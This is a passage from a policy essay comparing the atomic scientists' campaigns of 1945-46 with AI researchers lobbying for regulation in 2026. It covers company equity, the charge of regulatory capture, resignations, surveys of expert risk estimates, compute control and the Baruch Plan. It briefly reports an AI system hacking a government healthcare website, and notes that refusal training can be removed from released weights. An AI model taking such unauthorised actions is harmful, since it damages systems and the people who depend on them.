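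More cases would help, including some that do not fit the pattern of scientists succeeding when the public is aroused. In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to verify a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association, four American and Soviet physicists, including von Hippel, proposed that teams from both countries measure one test in each country using both sides' preferred methods. The governments did this in 1988, found that seismic measurements worked, and ratified the treaty in 1990. The dispute was technical and the scientists had a solution, so they did not need an angry public, although the end of the Cold War surely made ratification easier.

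Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's development for lessons about other technologies, notes that chance plays a large part in such histories and that events might go differently a second time. He recommends treating the story as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map.

### Evidence that could settle the question

For 1945, the most useful evidence would show when particular people changed their minds and what they had just read or heard. *The New World, 1939-1946* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission's origins, is a searchable starting point. Byron Miller's papers, which the American Institute of Physics lists as containing memoranda, notes and drafts of the legislation, could show where Snyder's office got its objections. If its lawyers wrote them down before 9 October, when the Chicago scientists first met to discuss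 the bill, Truman might well have withdrawn his support even if the scientists had not protested. If the memoranda repeat the Chicago and Oak Ridge petition point by point, the scientists deserve much of the credit.

Historians could similarly test whether the scientists shaped the content of the McMahon bill by comparing each new clause in its successive drafts with the scientists' memoranda and checking which came first. In the House, the letters and diaries of members of May's committee might show whether the protests changed any votes or only gave existing opponents better arguments. For the recombinant DNA bills, the key period is between July 1977, when Kennedy's committee approved his bill, and October, when Byrd had it set aside. Senate staff's vote counts from those months would show whether the bill lost its majority after the biologists' campaign or never had one.

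## Whether AI researchers are as independent and united

Congress had little reason to suspect the atomic scientists of protecting an investment. By the autumn of 1945 many of them were leaving army work for universities, and nobody could buy shares in the bomb project. Many of the AI researchers who now ask for safety rules work for the companies those rules would cover and own equity in them.

### Employers and money

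The physicists did have interests of their own. Fermi and his former colleagues in Rome held a patent on a way of slowing neutrons, for which the US government paid $300,000 in 1953. More importantly, postwar physics needed reactors and particle accelerators that few universities could afford. The new Atomic Energy Commission set up national laboratories to provide them, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Physicists who lobbied for a commission were therefore lobbying for an agency that would fund their field. But either bill would have created a commission that could fund research, so this interest does not explain why they preferred McMahon's.

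The sums in AI are far larger. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion in other forms of equity. At the offer price, these holdings were worth close to $250 billion. That averages more than $40 million for each of about 5,300 employees, although early employees own far more than recent ones. By one estimate, 600 people had more than $100 million each. Each of the seven founders had more than $20 billion.

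Equity gives AI staff a financial stake in almost every clause of a safety bill, but whether they gain or lose depends on the clause. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million if a law lowered the share price by a tenth, but might gain if the law mainly hampered a rival.

Researchers' shares in Anthropic give them little say in what the company asks of Congress. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, reports that the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Employees get a special class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters, though any common stock they own carries ordinary votes. Researchers who want Anthropic to support a stricter bill mostly have to persuade its founders.

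### Professors, staff and company heads

The atomic scientists of 1945 had both inside knowledge of the bomb and the freedom to criticise the government's plans for it. The AI researchers who know most about the newest models are usually the least independent.

Professors come closest to the physicists' position. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about AI's dangers. In October 2026 he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for public disclosure of AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). But outsiders cannot examine models that companies keep for internal use, and professors can have commercial interests too. Fei-Fei Li, who opposed California's SB 1047, co-founded an AI company in 2024, and Andrew Ng runs a fund that invests in AI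 start-ups.

Staff can describe what happens inside their companies, though each may see only part of it. Company heads see the most, own the largest stakes, and choose which bills their lobbyists support.

| Group | Income | Inside knowledge | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Wartime project wages, then mostly universities | They had built the bomb | Civilian control, less secrecy, international control |
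| AI professors | Universities and nonprofits; for some, their own companies | Little access to unreleased models | Licences, audits, an international regulator |
| AI company staff | Salaries and equity | Detailed but often partial | Tools to pace development; for a few, a ban on superintelligence |
| AI company heads | Large shareholdings in many cases | The broadest | Testing and limits that apply to the whole industry |

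A legislator who hears that "AI researchers" want a law should ask which of these groups wants it. Amodei trained as a physicist and did AI research, but when he asked for rules in 2026, he was also the head of a company preparing to sell shares.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has made this accusation for more than a year. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for state rules that harm start-ups. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks suggested after Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress that someone had "orchestrated" it.

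His argument depends on fixed costs. If a law made every developer spend $20 million a year on audits and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome such a law even if the audits made nobody safer.

Critics on the left instead suspect a financial motive. AI companies spend huge sums on computing power to keep up with their rivals, so they could all save money by slowing down together. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, think this may be the real reason the companies are interested in a slowdown. They describe the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint standards body as "cartelization", and recommend that Congress use existing laws instead of panicking. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate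 AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

AI companies also face the charge of "doom marketing", or advertising a product's power by calling it dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its competitors agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) points out that the company had filed confidentially to go public only days before.

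The best reply to the marketing charge comes from people who gave up money. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, and that he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. Joe Benton had left the company's safety team shortly before to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI. His *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) adds that Evan Hubinger, his former manager, was working on these dangers long before language models made anyone rich. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent. These facts make it hard to believe that the researchers are pretending, although their forecasts could still be wrong.

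Other evidence of independence is weaker. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) observes that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed in public. Those colleagues risked causing their employer some embarrassment, but they kept their jobs and shares. Signing the July 2026 letter was even easier, because Amodei and other senior executives signed it too. The few employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban went further against their companies' interests.

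The companies can also reply that their proposals would bind them first. Amodei's proposed wait between models and a government power to block training would both apply to the most advanced developers, and would barely affect a start-up that adapts small models. This answers Sacks's argument about fixed costs, at least for those two rules, but it doesn't answer Wimbish and Dayen, because if every leading company has to wait, each keeps its place and saves money.

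Anthropic's finances only partly support their suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it did not need a slowdown to survive. But it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with most of the proposed restraint conditional on the rest of the industry also holding back.

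A company could ask for an industry-wide slowdown because it fears the race or because it wants a cartel. The details of bills reveal more about its motives, especially where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's leaked draft, for example, has weak rules on outside evaluators and on blocking models. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* complains that Anthropic has watered down bills in the past and that selling shares to the public would weaken its governance. Congress could accept the companies' warnings and still write the rules on evaluators and blocking models without the companies.

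### Advisers who also worked for weapons-makers

Benjamin Wilson's history *Strange Stability* suggests that experts can have divided loyalties for decades without the public noticing. As Matias summarises the book, some Cold War scientists campaigned for arms control while working for weapons-makers and advising the government. Wilson calls the outlook that allowed this a "doctrine of development without deployment", under which a physicist could oppose deploying a weapon while being paid to help develop the next one.

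Wilson's most damaging case is the 1968 article on missile defence by Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, which von Hippel cites to show how independent scientists can change policy. According to Wilson, the two physicists first submitted a draft supporting the system, and editors at *Scientific American* guided them towards opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons-makers at the time. Later scientists took them as models of public-interest expertise without knowing about the contracts.

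The article's technical argument did not depend on who paid its authors, because any competent physicist could check whether decoys would confuse a radar. Readers were less able to judge what the authors had left out, or why they thought some weapons research was still worthwhile. In AI, outsiders can likewise check a published test of whether a model can break into a computer network, but they have to rely much more on a researcher's judgement when the researcher says that a company must build a dangerous model to learn how to make it safe.

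Matias compares this argument for building dangerous AI to "development without deployment", and warns that insiders can define words such as "safety" and "alignment" to suit themselves. He cites a naval officer's review of Wilson's book, which argues that physicists had unusual influence because governments rarely used nuclear weapons, so officials had to rely on experts' forecasts. Legislators are in a similar position when they consider forecasts of extinction from AI. Matias admits that independent researchers like himself have a financial interest, since they want governments and others to pay for outside evaluation.

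Most of Wilson's consultants came from a later period than the Federation's founders, and they show that the physicists' independence was partly temporary. In late 1945, the wartime project was shrinking and the Cold War weapons industry had hardly begun to hire. AI researchers, by contrast, are lobbying while their industry is at its richest.

### What a refusal to work is worth

The atomic scientists could threaten to stay away from government laboratories. Fermi said that without free research "we cannot work for the government," and that this was not a matter of his colleagues being unwilling. Officials had to take the threat seriously because few people could do the work and universities were eager to hire them.

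The threat to refuse to help did not last. During the war, Joseph Rotblat had been the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon an evil thing in any light. Truman went ahead despite their advice in January 1950. Fermi worked on the weapon at Los Alamos that summer, and Bethe, who had also opposed it, joined later.

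Belfield thought in 2020 that AI researchers had considerable bargaining power, based on a framework from labour economics. In that framework, workers are stronger when a company needs continuous work to keep its products running, when its customers care about its reputation, when replacements are scarce, and when the workers will act together. Belfield thought AI researchers did well on all four. One small British survey found that 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall. The weaknesses Belfield saw were low union membership and non-disclosure agreements that limited what researchers could say even after resigning.

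He expected universities to train more AI specialists and warned that this could reduce workers' power if demand did not keep up. By 2026 companies could also use AI models to do some of the work. If 100 researchers resign from a laboratory of 1,000 where people do all the research, the company loses about a tenth of its research capacity. If AI agents do half the research, it loses about a twentieth, and it may make up that loss by running more agents.

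The calculation leaves out differences in bargaining power among researchers. When agents do the routine work, the few people who choose the experiments and catch the agents' mistakes may become more valuable, because each of them directs much more work. A walkout by these people could still delay a model, while an ordinary engineer has less power than in 2020. If the companies fully automate AI research, even the senior researchers will lose most of their bargaining power, so those who want to use it have a reason to act soon.

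AI agents cannot easily replace employees as witnesses. Coxon was neither famous nor senior, yet Antonin counts more than 115 million views of his resignation message. His departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, but it prompted dozens of members of Congress to call for action. This suggests that AI staff have more influence over legislators by reporting what they know than over their employers by withholding work.

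Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies, and that researchers writing technical papers have little. The civic groups and trade unions that took the atomic scientists' case to voters did not depend on the Manhattan Project for jobs.

### Whether to leave the companies

In October 2026 Bengio asked AI company employees to use whatever leverage they had left by resigning. He made the request in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it could conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to release. He did not expect governments to regulate in time, and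 he rejected each company's belief that it must reach self-improving AI first because only it would act morally.

Bengio based part of the appeal on his own past, writing that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Removing the shares would not remove this kind of motivated reasoning, because it does not depend on a financial incentive. But Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. LawZero has no shareholders, but it competes with the companies for staff.

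He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only insiders have. Benton writes that safety researchers at the companies fear being replaced by less conscientious people if they leave, and taking part in enormous harm if they stay. Some people have joined the companies for the sake of safety. Joe Carlsmith, who had written long reports on how AI might seize power, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The job lets him contribute to decisions about how Claude should behave, which an outsider could criticise but not easily make.

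The answer depends partly on how many people leave. One safety researcher who resigns may only weaken the company's safety team. A hundred leaving together could embarrass the company, delay its work and give Congress a hundred informed witnesses. But none of them can know in advance whether the other 99 will go, so employees face a collective action problem like the one between their companies.

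Former AI employees' knowledge also goes out of date faster than the physicists' did. A physicist who left Los Alamos in 1945 could still explain the bomb accurately to Congress a year later, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. To reduce this problem, Benton wants companies to report their progress towards self-improving AI, disclose accidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessments. If outside evaluators had reliable access, researchers could see the evidence without giving up their freedom to discuss it.

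The atomic scientists' example favours people who have left, or are at least free to leave, because such people staffed the Federation's office. But the Federation was trying to influence a law on weapons that already existed, whereas Bengio wants researchers to stop building something that does not exist yet. Rotblat is the closer precedent for that, and his departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on it.

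### Disagreement about the danger

The senior and junior physicists who split over the May–Johnson bill agreed about what an atomic bomb would do. Their main technical dispute was about how soon other countries would have one. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In the 1946 book *One World or None*, Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz estimated that a determined country would need about five years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

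AI researchers disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to prevent. The largest survey to ask them about extinction is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group gave a median of 10 per cent that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

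The outcome in the second question is only one of the ways the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and the wording evidently affected their answers. The results show that many AI researchers took the danger seriously, but not how large it was. About two-thirds of the respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Someone can hold both opinions, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed and still worry about a 5 per cent chance of dying.

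A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability at most intellectual tasks. Progress since then has made that view harder to defend. Seventy per cent opposed halting research on such AI until complete safety and control mechanisms existed. The question did not offer testing or a short delay, which many of them might have accepted.

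AI experts' opinions of the industry seem to vary with where they work. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust it, or people who distrust companies may choose universities. Either way, a committee that calls mostly company witnesses will hear a more favourable account of the industry.

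In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals to try to explain the disagreement. They fell broadly into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

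All these surveys predate the accidents and warnings of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current opinion. The letter signed by Hinton, Bengio and 400 others cannot replace a new survey, because only people who agree with a letter sign it.

This kind of disagreement weakens lobbying more than the physicists' quarrel did. The younger scientists thought Oppenheimer backed the wrong bill, but he never told a committee that the bomb wasn't dangerous. A senator who dislikes AI regulation can find a distinguished researcher to say that the main danger is imaginary. AI researchers could reduce this problem by first asking for measures that don't depend on agreement about the probability of extinction, such as accident reporting. Researchers who think the risk is very high will object that such measures are too small.

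### The cost of speaking

Some physicists eventually suffered badly for their politics. In *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), the historian Jessica Wang describes how FBI investigations, loyalty checks and congressional accusations pushed scientists away from public campaigning. The Federation turned more to working quietly with officials and helping individual scientists who had trouble getting security clearances. Higinbotham's early cooperation with the FBI had not prevented suspicion.

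Edward Condon, who had taught physics to McMahon's committee, was one of the first prominent targets. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July, but the accusations continued. He left the government in 1951 to work for the glass manufacturer Corning, and gave up that job after the navy suspended his clearance in 1954.

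That year the civilian commission, which the scientists had helped to create, also voted four to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. His accusers cited his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. His support for the War Department's bill in 1945 did not protect him. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History traces such loyalty investigations partly to the security amendments in the 1946 Act.

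AI researchers have faced nothing comparable from the US government, though Sacks's suggestion about Coxon shows that officials may question a critic's motives. Their main risks come from their employers. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI abandoned the practice and released most former employees from their promises. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to give up such agreements and let staff report dangers anonymously.

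California's SB 53 has since given some of them legal protection. It covers large developers' employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious accidents, and protects them when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It offers much less to an engineer in another department, or to someone who takes a warning straight to the public. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect more employees and stop companies from making them sign away their rights.

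Neither measure would help a foreign researcher whose permission to live in the United States depends on a job. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after leaving an employer to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Congress could change that rule, and it could also ban contracts that silence former employees. The atomic scientists had less hope of help from Congress because some of its members were among their accusers.

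## Whether AI can be controlled as atomic energy was

The atomic scientists could ask for civilian control because the government already owned what they wanted civilians to run. In October 1945 the army held the bombs, the uranium, the secret reports and the huge plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington state. Congress had to decide which officials would take charge of them.

Civilians already run the private companies that own the leading AI models, so a law that put civilians in charge of AI would change almost nothing. AI researchers who want Congress to act are asking it to give the government power over private property, which the atomic scientists hardly needed to ask for.

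### The nearest things to civilian control

Even the government's own AI projects, such as the Trump administration's Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI, now depend on private owners. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects to comparing the mission with the Manhattan Project, because the government owned the bomb, while the Genesis Mission has private partners and no settled rules yet on who may sell its results.

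The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a closer model for AI than the 1946 Act. It let companies build and own nuclear reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. The commission was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, which gave it a reason to be lenient, and in 1974 Congress moved reactor regulation to a separate agency.

Some researchers want to borrow that agency's methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several recommend adapting nuclear safety regulation, for example by requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks fall below a fixed threshold. Others draw on nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident but limits the amount it must pay. These rules suit a privately owned industry, but they are harder to apply to AI because engineers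 can predict a reactor's behavior much better than a new model's.

Limits on military use are another possible counterpart, and they caused a dispute in early 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The company sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

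The atomic scientists wanted a statute to keep military officers from running atomic energy, but in this dispute a company set the limits through its terms of use. The department reasonably objected that a private supplier should not decide what an elected government's forces may do. Congress, however, had not decided this either. A law listing the permitted military uses of AI would come closer to what the atomic scientists meant by civilian control than any company's contract could.

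Gibbons draws a different parallel, between the American president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, and the head of a frontier AI company, who can release a model that might eventually help other people harm millions. Some members of Congress want more than one person to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI would require an outside evaluator or a public official to approve a company's most capable models before their release.

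### Uranium, chips and copies

During and after the war, General Groves tried to gain control of the world's uranium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy written with AI in mind, reports his claim in December 1945 that a trust set up by the United States and Britain controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. Groves thought the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not use it quickly without a "revolution in extraction techniques". Partly for this reason, he expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for decades. It lasted four years, partly because the Soviet Union also mined uranium in the parts of Europe it occupied.

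Advanced computer chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium. Only a few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, housed in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can therefore control hardware more easily than data or algorithms. They also admit that the comparison has limits, because chips aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and a finished model can spread in a way that no nuclear material can.

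Researchers call the numbers in a finished model its weights. A trillion weights at one byte each would make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent anywhere in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The owner still has the original after it is copied. By contrast, a bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki used up about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to Wellerstein, and that plutonium had to be made in a reactor.

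Whoever steals or downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and running a million copies takes a great many. Controlling hardware can therefore limit how widely people use a dangerous model, even after its weights have leaked. But running one copy takes far less computing than training the model did. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so a legal limit based on today's computing needs would miss a growing number of dangerous models. Groves made a similar mistake when he assumed that his rivals would not find better ways to use what they had.

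Inspectors would also have trouble because the same data centre can serve a hospital, an army and a company training a dangerous model. Baker, another researcher in the review, is fairly optimistic. He argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking some nuclear treaties if governments focus on chips and develop the technical methods early. An early start matters because those methods take years to build and test.

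### What a disaster changes

Hiroshima made the danger of atomic bombs easy to see, but Americans did not agree on what to do about it. In October 1945, 85 per cent of respondents to one poll approved of the bomb's use, and only 17 per cent wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the United Nations Security Council (Melillo, in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*). This disagreement qualifies the claim, common among critics of the nuclear comparison, that Hiroshima created a consensus about the danger which AI lacks.

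Judging by other answers from those months, people wanted safety from the bomb without giving anything up. Zaidi and Dafoe report that about 70 per cent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, though 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Two-thirds liked the idea of an agreement never to use atomic bombs in war.

The American government bombed Hiroshima deliberately, to defeat an enemy, and the war ended a few days later. Many Americans saw the bombing as evidence that the bomb was useful. An AI accident that harmed people in the country that built the system would probably affect public opinion differently.

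So far, the accidents have been much smaller. Bhardwaj's main example in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* is an AI system that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Bhardwaj fears that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a city's water supply. The companies are "hostages of one another" because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow and could hurt the whole industry.

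Bhardwaj recommends that frontier AI companies learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The accident killed nobody directly, so a disaster far less terrible than Hiroshima can change an industry. But the operators also had a federal regulator that could close their plants, and frontier AI companies have no such regulator.

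### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission (separate from the American one) to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position, and the committee turned to five consultants, with David Lilienthal as chairman. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, so he taught the others the science and drafted much of the text.

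Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) spent seven weeks producing *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They began from a weakness in the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to watch every kilogram and guess at the country's intentions.

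The consultants wanted inspectors not to have to guess what a plant was for. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safe work, such as medical research, under its licence. If inspectors found a national government running a dangerous plant, they would know at once that it had broken the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also do its own research on explosives so that it would know what to look for.

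The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system broke down, no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its soil.

The report's weak point was its distinction between safe and dangerous work. The consultants hoped to make more work safe by "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in another form of the same element so that the fuel would still produce power but would not explode. They admitted that a capable country might reverse the process. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report came out, and within two weeks Groves had gathered leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine it, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Denaturing never worked as well as the consultants had hoped.

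AI companies rely on something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model remains useful, but people who have its weights can often remove the refusals with a little more training. A treaty that classified such a model as safe would repeat the consultants' mistake.

The transition was also difficult. The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages, and the report did not specify when it had to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that just the information needed for the negotiations might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort by a year.

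### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. On 14 June 1946 he proposed an authority much like the one the consultants had proposed, with several additions of his own.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for debate. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium. America would stop making bombs only when the whole control system was working. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the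 consultants had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, though only the United States had any. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Wellerstein points out that this plan required complete faith that Stalin would police himself.

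Many people who liked the consultants' report, including Oppenheimer, thought Baruch had wrecked it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered the quarrel over the veto pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, whatever the voting rules were. Wellerstein judges Baruch less harshly, because later treaties ran into the same problems with violations and inspections that Baruch had insisted on addressing at the start.

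Some atomic scientists had objected to the veto before Baruch did. Inkstick recounts that four of them at Oak Ridge wrote to 154 leading figures in science, culture and politics to ask how to create a world government. More than a hundred replied. The Oak Ridge associations wanted to replace the veto with world law "from which no state is exempt". Their aims were nobler than Baruch's, but they would have asked Stalin to give up even more.

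Neither government acted as if it expected an agreement, and the Atomic Archive calls the six months of talks a debate "in name only". In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll and invited the world's press to watch. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on Christmas Day. Five days later the United Nations commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

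### The scientists' appeal to the public

The atomic scientists tried to build public support for international control. Oppenheimer also tried to persuade Truman in October 1945, but the meeting went badly. Truman told him that the Soviets would never get the bomb. Oppenheimer was too upset to argue well and said he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

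On 14 February 1946 Higinbotham asked the War Advertising Council, which produced the government's wartime publicity, for a national campaign on behalf of the Federation. The Canadian spy arrests became news two days later. The advertisements did not air on radio until late summer, after the Soviet Union had rejected Baruch's plan. They reached a huge audience through programmes such as Bob Hope's, but contained little more than advice to read the newspapers, form discussion groups and learn what scientists had to say.

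Melillo blames the campaign's failure on this lack of anything specific to do, as well as on the scientists' disagreements and shortage of money. They assumed that people who understood the danger would naturally support the remedy. The contrast with their work on the May–Johnson bill supports this criticism, because a worried citizen could write to a particular congressman about that bill.

Melillo goes too far in arguing that the failure helped make the arms race possible. Better advertisements might have kept Truman interested longer, but advertising and radio broadcasts aimed at Americans could not have made Stalin accept inspectors.

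### Why the plans failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, so better diplomacy probably would not have saved it.

The order of the stages was one cause. If the Soviet Union revealed its uranium and laboratories first, the Americans could learn what they wanted and then abandon the agreement with their bombs intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that America was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to go on playing. If America disarmed first, the Soviets could abandon the agreement with their uranium and laboratories still secret.

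Inspection created another dilemma. Only inspectors with enough access to find a secret bomb factory would have reassured the Americans, but those inspectors could also have located targets for an American attack, and they would have opened up a society that Stalin meant to keep closed.

Neither leader wanted an agreement badly enough to take such risks. American officials thought they would stay ahead for many years and needed the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building his own. The Soviet documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

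The scientists' domestic lobbying also used up time and goodwill that they needed for their larger aim, international control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein's judgement that American scientists spent far more effort on civilian control in 1946 than on examining their government's international plans. The fight over the McMahon bill divided the scientists, tied the international question to party politics and encouraged Truman to choose a negotiator who would please Congress. Still, they could hardly have ignored the May–Johnson bill, which made no allowance for an international agreement.

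### Did secrecy at home do the damage?

The 1946 Act does not seem to explain the failure to agree on international control, though it set a poor example of cooperation by classifying a whole subject and cutting off Britain. Gromyko made his counter-proposal on 19 June, a month before the House passed the bill. The Act also let a later treaty override it, and Baruch planned to release most information only after countries had ratified the agreement. A more open law would not have met Stalin's main objections, which were to American bombs and foreign inspectors.

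Wartime secrecy did more harm. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was nearly right. But Groves controlled the information and could dismiss people who disagreed with him as ignorant of the facts. He also had more influence on Truman. Secrecy even misled the armed forces. In January 1946 their planners assumed they would need 196 atomic bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, when the United States had only a handful. Officials who overestimated the stockpile and the length of the monopoly had less reason to bargain.

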